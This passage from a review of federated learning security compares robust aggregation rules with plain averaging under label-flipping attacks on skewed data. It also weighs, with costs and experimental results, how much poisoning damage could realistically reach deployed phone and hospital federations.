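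To fake a report, however, an attacker has to keep the original labels and interfere with the program, because a client that alters its stored labels once and then runs the ordinary software automatically reports on the altered labels. Another untested weakness is the limit on exclusions. The server can exclude at most 40% of clients, the largest malicious share that Rahman and colleagues tried, so some malicious clients would remain if their share were higher.

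### Rules that limit any client's pull

A robust aggregation rule combines the clients' updates so that a minority of extreme values has little effect, without needing to identify the attackers. In the trimmed mean, a common example, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter, discards the $k$ largest and the $k$ smallest, where $k$ is the number of malicious clients it expects, and averages the rest. Centred clipping moves updates that lie too far from a reference point closer to it before averaging. FABA repeatedly removes the update farthest from the average of those that remain.

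All these rules assume that honest updates resemble each other, and skewed data break this assumption. Suppose ten honest clients each hold one clothing class, and consider the constant $b$ for "shirt" in the final layer. On the shirt client's images, the model gives "shirt" a probability of 0.5, so that client's step raises $b$ by 0.5 times the learning rate. On the other clients' images, the model gives "shirt" a probability of 0.02, so each of their steps lowers $b$ by 0.02 times the learning rate.

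| Rule | Calculation | Change in the "shirt" constant |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.5 − 9 × 0.02) / 10 | +0.032 |
| Trimmed mean, $k = 1$ | Average of eight values of −0.02 | −0.02 |

The trimmed mean discards the only client that knows anything about shirts, and the model unlearns the class without any attacker being present.

### Why the plain mean can be the better rule

Peng and colleagues used this weakness to prove a theorem about attackers who can change only labels. They compare two distances. The first is $A$, introduced earlier, which measures how far a malicious client's gradient can lie from the honest average. The second is $\xi$, the greatest distance between any honest client's gradient and that average, which measures how much honest clients differ. $A$ is bounded if a malicious client can change only labels, but has no limit if the client can upload arbitrary numbers.

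A rule is $\rho$-robust if its output always stays within $\rho$ times the honest spread of the honest average:

$$\|\mathrm{Rule}(y_1,\dots,y_W) - \bar y\| \le \rho \max_{w\ \text{honest}} \|y_w - \bar y\|.$$

Here the $y_w$ are the messages from $W$ clients and $\bar y$ is the average of the honest ones. Peng and colleagues then bound the error that remains after long training, measured as before by the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient. The bound is of order $\rho^2\xi^2$ for a $\rho$-robust rule and $m^2A^2$ for the plain mean, where $m$ is the share of clients that are malicious. Both bounds have the same hidden constants.

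When honest clients hold similar data, $\xi$ is close to zero, and a robust rule can remove almost all the harm, while the mean still has an error of $m^2A^2$. As the honest clients' data diverge, $\xi$ grows and so does the robust rule's error, but the mean's bound does not contain $\xi$.

How far the data must diverge for the mean to have the smaller bound depends on $\rho$. Peng and colleagues prove that $\rho$ is at least $m/(1-2m)$ or 1, whichever is smaller. With 10% of clients malicious, the best possible rule has $\rho = 0.125$, so the mean has the smaller bound only if $A$ is less than $1.25\,\xi$. The malicious client's gradient can then be only slightly more unusual than that of the most unusual honest client. Actual rules have weaker guarantees. For the trimmed mean with ten clients, one of them malicious, the proven $\rho$ is 1.125, and the mean has the smaller bound until $A$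 exceeds about $11\,\xi$. This wider range may overstate the mean's advantage, because a rule can perform better than its proven guarantee.

No rule can remove the error completely, because the server can't tell an attacker from an unusual honest client. Suppose a model has one parameter and ten clients. The value 0 best fits the data of nine clients, and the value 1 best fits the data of the tenth. If the tenth client is malicious, the right answer is 0. But the tenth could be honest, and one of the other nine could be malicious but send what an honest client would. The right answer is then the average of eight zeros and a one, about 0.11. The server receives the same ten messages in both cases, so its answer must be wrong in at least one of them.

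| Rule | Result | Error if the odd client is malicious | Error if the odd client is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Drop the odd client | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Best compromise | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

Peng and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that no rule that treats clients alike can guarantee an error below the order of $m^2\min(A^2, \xi^2)$. If honest clients differ so much that $A$ is at most of the same order as $\xi$, the mean's error of $m^2A^2$ matches this limit. The mean is then order-optimal, meaning that no such rule can guarantee an error smaller by more than a constant factor.

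As attackers become more common, the errors of the trimmed mean and FABA grow faster than the mean's, while centred clipping's error grows more slowly. The next table gives each rule's error relative to the mean's when $A$ and $\xi$ are of the same order. The figures leave out constants, including a factor in the trimmed mean's proof that depends on the number of clients, so they show how the errors grow but don't rank the rules.

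| Rule | Order of the error | $m = 0.1$ | $m = 0.2$ | $m = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $m^2\xi^2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | $m^2\xi^2/(1-2m)^2$ | 1.6 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| Centred clipping | $m\,\xi^2$ | 10 | 5 | 3.3 |
| FABA | $m^2\xi^2/(1-3m)^2$ | 2.0 | 6.3 | 100 |

The theorems assume smooth losses, gradients with limited random variation and, for the mean, a finite $A$. They also assume that every client takes part in every round, holds the same amount of data and sends a running average of its gradients after each step. FedAvg clients instead take many steps between averages, and in several of the experiments described earlier, this seems to be how a minority of clients with wrong labels did damage that the pooled mix of labels can't explain. The theorems don't cover accuracy on a particular class, or feature noise. An attacker who can choose the features freely can make them,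 and therefore the gradients, very large.

### Ten clients, one of them malicious

Peng and colleagues tested the theory with ten clients, one of which flipped its labels, either by the fixed rule $9 - y$ or dynamically. They trained softmax regression and a small network on MNIST, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

On IID data, the robust rules clearly beat the mean in softmax regression, but in the two neural networks the mean did as well as they did and came close to the attack-free accuracy. On the most uneven split, where each client held one whole class, every rule fell short of the attack-free accuracy. The mean was the best rule in all three tasks, and the trimmed mean failed altogether on the neural networks. The mean was generally still the best on this split with two or three malicious clients instead of one.

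In the fully skewed split, with ten classes and ten clients, the malicious client holds every training example of its class, so all the labels for that class are wrong. No aggregation rule that learns only from the clients can correct this. The choice of rule can help only on the other nine classes, where the mean does best because it doesn't discard honest clients.

The results are more mixed at intermediate degrees of skew. The table shows the small network's accuracy on MNIST when the one malicious client flips none or all of its labels by the rule $9 - y$.

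| $\alpha$ | Labels flipped | Mean | Trimmed mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 94.4% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 93.9% | 93.6% |
| 1 | All | 94.2% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 94.1% | 94.3% |
| 0.1 | None | 94.1% | 91.3% | 92.5% | 94.0% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | All | 83.3% | 80.5% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 0.03 | None | 94.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 86.3% | 85.2% |
| 0.03 | All | 83.1% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 74.4% | 94.0% |
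| 0.01 | None | 94.6% | 80.1% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| 0.01 | All | 85.1% | 72.6% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 81.6% |

In the rows without flipping, the robust rules lost between 3 and 14.5 points at $\alpha = 0.01$, while the mean lost nothing. But with all the labels flipped, the mean was about 11 points worse than FABA and LFighter at $\alpha = 0.1$, which most papers regard as severe skew. At $\alpha = 0.03$, LFighter still led by 11 points. The mean beat every other rule under full flipping only at $\alpha = 0.01$.

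Under full flipping at $\alpha = 0.1$ and below, the mean lost 9 to 11 points of accuracy, about as much as if it had misclassified every example of one of the ten digits. The malicious client probably held most of the examples of one digit in these splits, and its wrong labels outweighed the right ones. The mean did better under partial attacks. When the client flipped 60% of its labels, the mean's accuracy was at least 93.6% at every degree of skew, and it beat all the robust rules at $\alpha = 0.05$ and below.

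Peng and colleagues recommend the mean when data are sufficiently heterogeneous or the disturbance from wrong labels is comparable to the differences between honest clients. Their results suggest a narrower rule for small federations, because one client that flips all its labels can hold most of a class's examples even when the data split is far from extreme.

### Defences that expect honest clients to differ

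Newer defences avoid the choice between the mean and a rule that penalises unusual clients. In Shrestha and Joshi (2026), the server applies each update separately to the global model and measures the change in accuracy on 1,000 clean validation images. Because an honest client with skewed data can lower this accuracy, the server compares each client with the round's median instead of requiring an improvement. It then computes a trust score from this comparison, the update's direction and length, and the client's record. One version only weights updates by trust. The other also rejects extreme updates and applies a trimmed mean to the rest.

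The table gives accuracy averaged over five seeds for the runs described earlier, in which ten of 50 clients relabelled every handwritten digit $y$ as $y+1$.

| Rule | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 77.5% | 89.4% |
| Trust weighting | 98.4% | 96.4% |
| Trust weighting and rejection | 98.4% | 95.3% |

The trimmed mean was weaker than it could have been because it removed only one value from each end. On average, two of the ten clients in a round were malicious, and at least two were malicious in about two thirds of rounds.

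Rejecting updates had the drawback expected from Peng and colleagues' argument. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the server rejected 96% of the malicious updates and 10% of the honest ones. At $\alpha = 0.1$, it rejected 89% of the malicious updates and 23% of the honest ones, and accuracy ended about a point below that of trust weighting alone, which accepted every update. Under strong skew, keeping all the clients but weighting them unequally worked best.

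The 17-point lead of trust weighting over FedAvg at $\alpha = 0.1$ doesn't contradict the theorem, whose limit on what any rule can achieve applies to a server that has only the clients' messages. With a clean validation set, the server can tell whether the odd client in the ten-client example is honest. The two studies also differ in training. Shrestha and Joshi's server sampled a fifth of the clients each round, and their clients took about 37 steps per round, compared with one for Peng and colleagues'. Shrestha and Joshi's results are for MNIST only, with one share of attackers.

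Defences that have no clean data do worse under strong skew, as the limit would suggest. In Rahman and colleagues' runs at $\alpha = 0.1$, LFighter scored about two points below plain FedAvg. AntiFLipper scored five points above FedAvg, and higher in all three seeds, but three points below it when there were no attackers. An operator who expects strong skew and few attackers would have reason to keep plain averaging.

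*GShield* assumes that the first 5 to 15 rounds are free of attacks and records how similar the clients' final-layer gradients are to each other in those rounds. Later it leaves out updates whose similarity falls outside the recorded range. On the CIC-Darknet2020 traffic data, four existing defences lost almost all source-class recall once a fifth of the clients were malicious: the median, the trimmed mean, FLAME (which groups similar updates, clips them and adds noise) and Krum (which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours). With a quarter of the clients malicious and five clean rounds at the start, GShield kept recall at 76.8%.

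GShield's advantage was much smaller on Fashion-MNIST, where its recall was 92.3%, compared with 80.5% to 88.8% for the other four defences in the same setting. An attacker present from the first round could also shape the record of normal behaviour.

All of these tests used wrong labels, so we can only infer how the defences would treat feature noise. AntiFLipper might well exclude a client with noisy images. A model that has seen few such images misclassifies many of them, so the client's reported accuracy would be lower than expected from its class mix. FLTrust would probably keep the client at reduced weight, because its update still points broadly towards the right answers. Excluding such clients would have lowered accuracy in the CIFAR-10 runs where they added three or four points, but would probably have helped on skin lesions, where including them did more harm than leaving them out.

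## How much damage would reach a deployed system?

In most of the experiments described so far, between 10% and 40% of the clients were malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that no attacker could plausibly control such a large share of a large deployed system. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control a quarter of its clients. They find that at realistic shares, data poisoning does little harm even when the server uses plain averaging.

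### Phones and organisations

The damage that reaches a deployed system depends on who the clients are. In cross-device federated learning, the clients are thousands to billions of phones or similar devices, and the server picks a small fraction of them in each round. In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are at most about a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round.

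Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that at most 0.1% of phones would be malicious for data poisoning, and at most 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the phone's software. At their estimate of about $25 per phone, buying 0.1% of Gboard's clients would cost $25 million, and buying a quarter of them would cost over $6 billion. The attacker would also have to avoid malware scanners, and could earn more by using the phones to steal passwords or commit bank fraud.

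These limits are estimates from surveys and expert discussions, including a Google workshop, not from counts of malicious clients in a running system. Two of the four authors were at Google Research, so they knew such systems well but also had an interest in the systems' reputation.

The paper narrows eight possible threat models to two: one-time data poisoning by an attacker who can't see the model, and repeated model poisoning. The eight come from whether an attacker alters data or updates, sees the model or not, and acts once or repeatedly. Model poisoning requires seeing the model, which rules out two combinations. The paper also rules out data poisoning by an attacker who sees the model, because that attacker has already broken into the phones and would choose model poisoning, which is stronger. It rules out repeated data poisoning by an attacker who can't see the model, because that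 attacker can't adapt the poisoned data from round to round.

### Results with thousands of clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues then tested untargeted attacks on three public datasets, because real federated datasets are proprietary. One of them, Purchase, consists of shopping records with 600 yes-or-no features each. The table shows the data-poisoning runs with plain averaging.

| | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Purchase |
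|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 62 | 10 | 100 |
| Clients | 34,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Clients picked per round | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Rounds | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Examples at an average honest client | About 20 | 50 | About 37 |
| Malicious clients at a 0.1% share | 34 | 1 | 5 |
| Poisoned examples at each | 20,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Accuracy without an attack | 83.4% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| Accuracy with 0.1% malicious | 81.4% | 85.1% | 85.3% |

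Model poisoning by a tenth of that share did more damage, cutting accuracy to 73.4%, 82.9% and 76.4%.

To build such large poisoned datasets, the malicious clients pooled their data and added copies with Gaussian noise in the features. They flipped the labels using either a permutation equivalent to the rule $9 - y$ or dynamic flipping, for which the attacker trained a stand-in for the shared model on its own data. Dynamic flipping was weaker when the stand-in had a different architecture from the real model.

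The poisoned dataset may have been less harmful than its size suggests. If the single malicious client held an average amount of CIFAR-10 data, it would have started with about 50 images, so its 50,000 examples would be roughly a thousand noisy copies of each. An attacker who collected varied images from the web might do more harm.

The paper gives two different figures for the loss on FEMNIST. The figure in its introduction is two points, as in the table, but the one in its results section is about five points, from a baseline of 82.3%.

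The choice of measure can also make the attacks look less harmful. Shejwalkar and colleagues compare the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, with and without the attack. If accuracy collapsed in the rounds that included a malicious client and then recovered, this measure would not show it.

Rounds with a malicious client are rare at these shares, which is the paper's main explanation for the small losses. On CIFAR-10, the server picks the one malicious client in 2.5% of rounds, so honest clients have 40 rounds on average to repair the damage before the next attack. On FEMNIST, about 5% of rounds include a malicious client. Tolpegin and colleagues tested much higher shares and also found that models recovered quickly once malicious clients left.

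### Why a limit on each client's data helps

Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend limiting the size of each client's dataset as a simple defence against data poisoning. This should work because FedAvg weights each client's update by the size of its dataset. In the CIFAR-10 setup, a round with one malicious client also has 24 honest clients with about 50 images each, so the malicious client's weight depends on how many images it has relative to their total of about 1,200.

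| Images at the malicious client | Weight in its round under dataset weighting | Training steps in the round |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | About 13 |
| 500 | 29% | About 125 |
| 5,000 | 81% | About 1,250 |
| 50,000 | 98% | About 12,500 |

A cap of 50 images reduces the attacker's weight from 98% to 4%. It also cuts the attacker's training on wrong labels from 12,500 steps to 13, so the attacker returns a model much closer to the one it received.

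Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the effect of dataset size to these longer updates, not to the weights. Their results suggest that their server weighted all clients equally. They report negligible accuracy losses even with 10% of clients malicious, as long as each held at most 100 times the average amount of data. If the server had weighted clients by dataset size, malicious clients at that limit would have had about 92% of the weight in a typical CIFAR-10 round, and the model could hardly have kept its accuracy. A server that does weight clients by dataset size therefore needs a much lower limit than 100 times the average.

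The size of the benefit is unclear. The paper also reports that the losses from data poisoning under plain averaging are not trivial and depend on the dataset.

A cap on weights also leaves a client little to gain by lying about the size of its dataset. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) points out that clients declare their own dataset sizes and the server cannot check them, so an attacker can claim a huge dataset to get a high weight. But even with a cap, a client with altered software could declare 50 images and train on 50,000, so the server would also have to limit the length of the update.

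Norm-bounding shrinks any update longer than a set threshold. When at most 1% of clients were malicious, the attacks lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings under norm-bounding and the other robust rules that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested. They recommend norm-bounding because it takes the server little more computation than plain averaging, whereas Multi-Krum has to compare every pair of updates. Rahman and colleagues note that label flipping can produce updates of ordinary length, which norm-bounding would leave unchanged.

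### What malicious clients cost

A cap applies to each client, so an attacker can get around it by adding more. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares the cost of taking over real participants with that of adding fake ones. An attacker can run many fake clients on one machine with a free phone emulator, but these clients hold no real user data.

In one cost estimate, the attacker buys hacked devices, such as traffic cameras or routers, for $1 each, and one in 100 already runs the target application. Getting 100 compromised clients with real data therefore takes 10,000 devices and costs $10,000. Fake clients can run on any device, so 100 of them cost $100. The attacker can also combine the two by using real data from a few compromised clients to train an image generator that produces data for the fake ones.

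Mozaffari and colleagues tested these attackers on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, not counting any fake ones, and a server that took the median of the updates. The table shows the results when 20% of clients were malicious.

| Attacker's clients | Cost | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 compromised, 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.6% |

These attackers altered their updates directly, so the accuracies don't show how much damage label flipping would do. The costs are still relevant because a fake client could also run the ordinary software on mislabelled public images, if suitable images exist.

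Fake clients weaken Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument most for small, open systems. They assume that the operator has already dealt with mass fake accounts. For fake clients to make up 10% of the total, an attacker needs about 111 of them in a system with 1,000 honest clients, and about 111 million in a system with a billion. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that attackers can't add fake clients on a large scale to systems such as Gboard and Siri, but they consider applications built on third-party software vulnerable.

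### Federations of a few organisations

In a federation of ten organisations, one bad member is 10% of the participants and takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that data poisoning has no effect on such federations, even with plain averaging.

One study simulated 50 organisations that train on data from their users, such as bank customers or patients. Some users were malicious, and each of them supplied 100 times the average amount of data. The losses were negligible whether the malicious users were spread evenly or concentrated in a few organisations. In the study's example of concentration, all the malicious users belong to one of the 50 organisations, or 2%.

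This result doesn't rule out harm in smaller federations. In Peng and colleagues' tests, plain averaging lost about ten points when one client in ten flipped all its labels and the data were strongly skewed. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue against the threat of model poisoning on the grounds that organisations are bound by contract and have professionally maintained software. But a hospital can consistently mislabel its records by accident, for example by misreading a coding scheme, and contracts don't prevent that.

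One member can have even more influence if it holds a large share of the data. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) studies federations of four to six hospitals. In Fed-ISIC2019, a set of skin-lesion images from six centres, one centre holds 53.4% of the training data. If that centre held the same share of every class and relabelled all its examples of one class, more than half of that class's training labels would be wrong.

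The usual defences can make this worse. A weighted median picks the value at which the running total of the weights reaches 50%, and here that value always comes from the largest centre. In training without an attack, the other five centres had almost no influence on the result. Krum, Multi-Krum and a stricter relative called Bulyan all need more than four hospitals to tolerate a malicious one. If two of four hospitals are malicious, no robust rule is valid.

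*A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) measures an attack by the malicious share of clients or of examples, whichever is larger. This accounts for attackers who control many clients with few examples as well as those who control few clients with many examples.

Capping each client's data can also waste a lot of data in small federations. The server would have to ignore about 30% of all the data to reduce the largest skin-lesion centre to a third of the total weight. In a federation of thousands of phones, a cap affects only the few clients with unusually large datasets.

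The same number of wrong labels can do different amounts of harm depending on how many clients hold them. *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack* (2024) tested seven model types, from logistic regression to neural networks, with 10 and 100 clients. For a given total of flipped labels, some model types did better when a few clients flipped many labels, and others when many clients flipped a few. A share of malicious clients that is safe for one model type may therefore not be safe for another.

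### Harm to a single class

Shejwalkar and colleagues measured only overall accuracy. If FEMNIST's 62 classes were equally common, getting every example of one class wrong would lower overall accuracy by only 1.6 points. The two-point loss could be a slight decline in every class or a severe one in a few.

The direct evidence suggests that targeted attacks do little damage when few clients are malicious, at least to common classes. In Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments, the attacked class lost at most 1.4 points of recall with 2% of clients malicious, which is 20 times the proposed limit for phones. But every client in these experiments had a similar mix of ten common classes.

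A rare class could be much easier to attack. Suppose that in a network of 100,000 phones, only 500 honest phones hold examples of a certain class, with four each, or 2,000 in total. If 0.1% of the phones are malicious and the server caps each client at 50 examples, each of the 100 malicious phones can still hold 50 relabelled examples of the rare class. Together they would hold 5,000 wrong labels, which is 71% of the labels for that class but only about 0.1% of the network's data.

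Under the pooled-label formula, the model would then stop recognising the class, but if clients are selected at random, both groups would take part only occasionally. The attacker would also need to know which class is rare and obtain examples of it.

The opposite view is that averaging dilutes mislabelled data. Nguyen and colleagues' 2026 review cites one study for this claim, *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018). The study trained ten clients on Fashion-MNIST, all taking part in every round. One malicious client added up to 1,000 copies of a single image with a wrong label, sometimes with slight noise, to make the model misclassify that image. The attack failed completely. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which scales down the malicious client's update.

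The result fits the pooled-label formula. Fashion-MNIST has 6,000 training images per class, so the 1,000 copies would make up about a seventh of the examples of that kind, leaving most of the labels correct. The study shows that honest clients can dilute the attack when they hold plenty of similar, correctly labelled images, but it doesn't cover rare classes or an attack on a whole class.

### Newer tests under more realistic conditions

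Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, re-tested published attacks under conditions closer to deployment. They simulated 100 clients with skewed data and uneven computing power and connections, and made between 1% and 10% of them malicious. They had the server pick ten clients at random each round. They criticise earlier studies for placing a fixed number of attackers in every round. For at least four of the ten to be attackers in 99% of rounds, for example, about 70 of the 100 clients would have to be malicious.

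Chen and colleagues found that idealised tests often overstate the risk. Attacks that had looked strong on every dataset in those tests became unstable under more realistic conditions, and their success sometimes fell as the share of malicious clients rose. Several attacks on images and text still worked. They report results only for backdoors, although their test software also includes label flipping, so their results support Shejwalkar and colleagues' findings only indirectly.

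They also list 14 federated learning platforms and simulators from companies and universities. All offer FedAvg, and 11 list no defence against poisoning, so in practice protection depends mostly on random client selection and on how hard it is for an attacker to join.

*Federated Art Chase* tested another newer setting, federated fine-tuning of pretrained models. Relabelling did little harm unless every client took part, but a backdoor attack on the same system succeeded steadily more often as the share of malicious clients grew, while accuracy on clean images stayed close to normal. A system that resists relabelling may therefore still be vulnerable to other kinds of data poisoning.

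All these measurements come from simulations, not from an attack on a live federated system.
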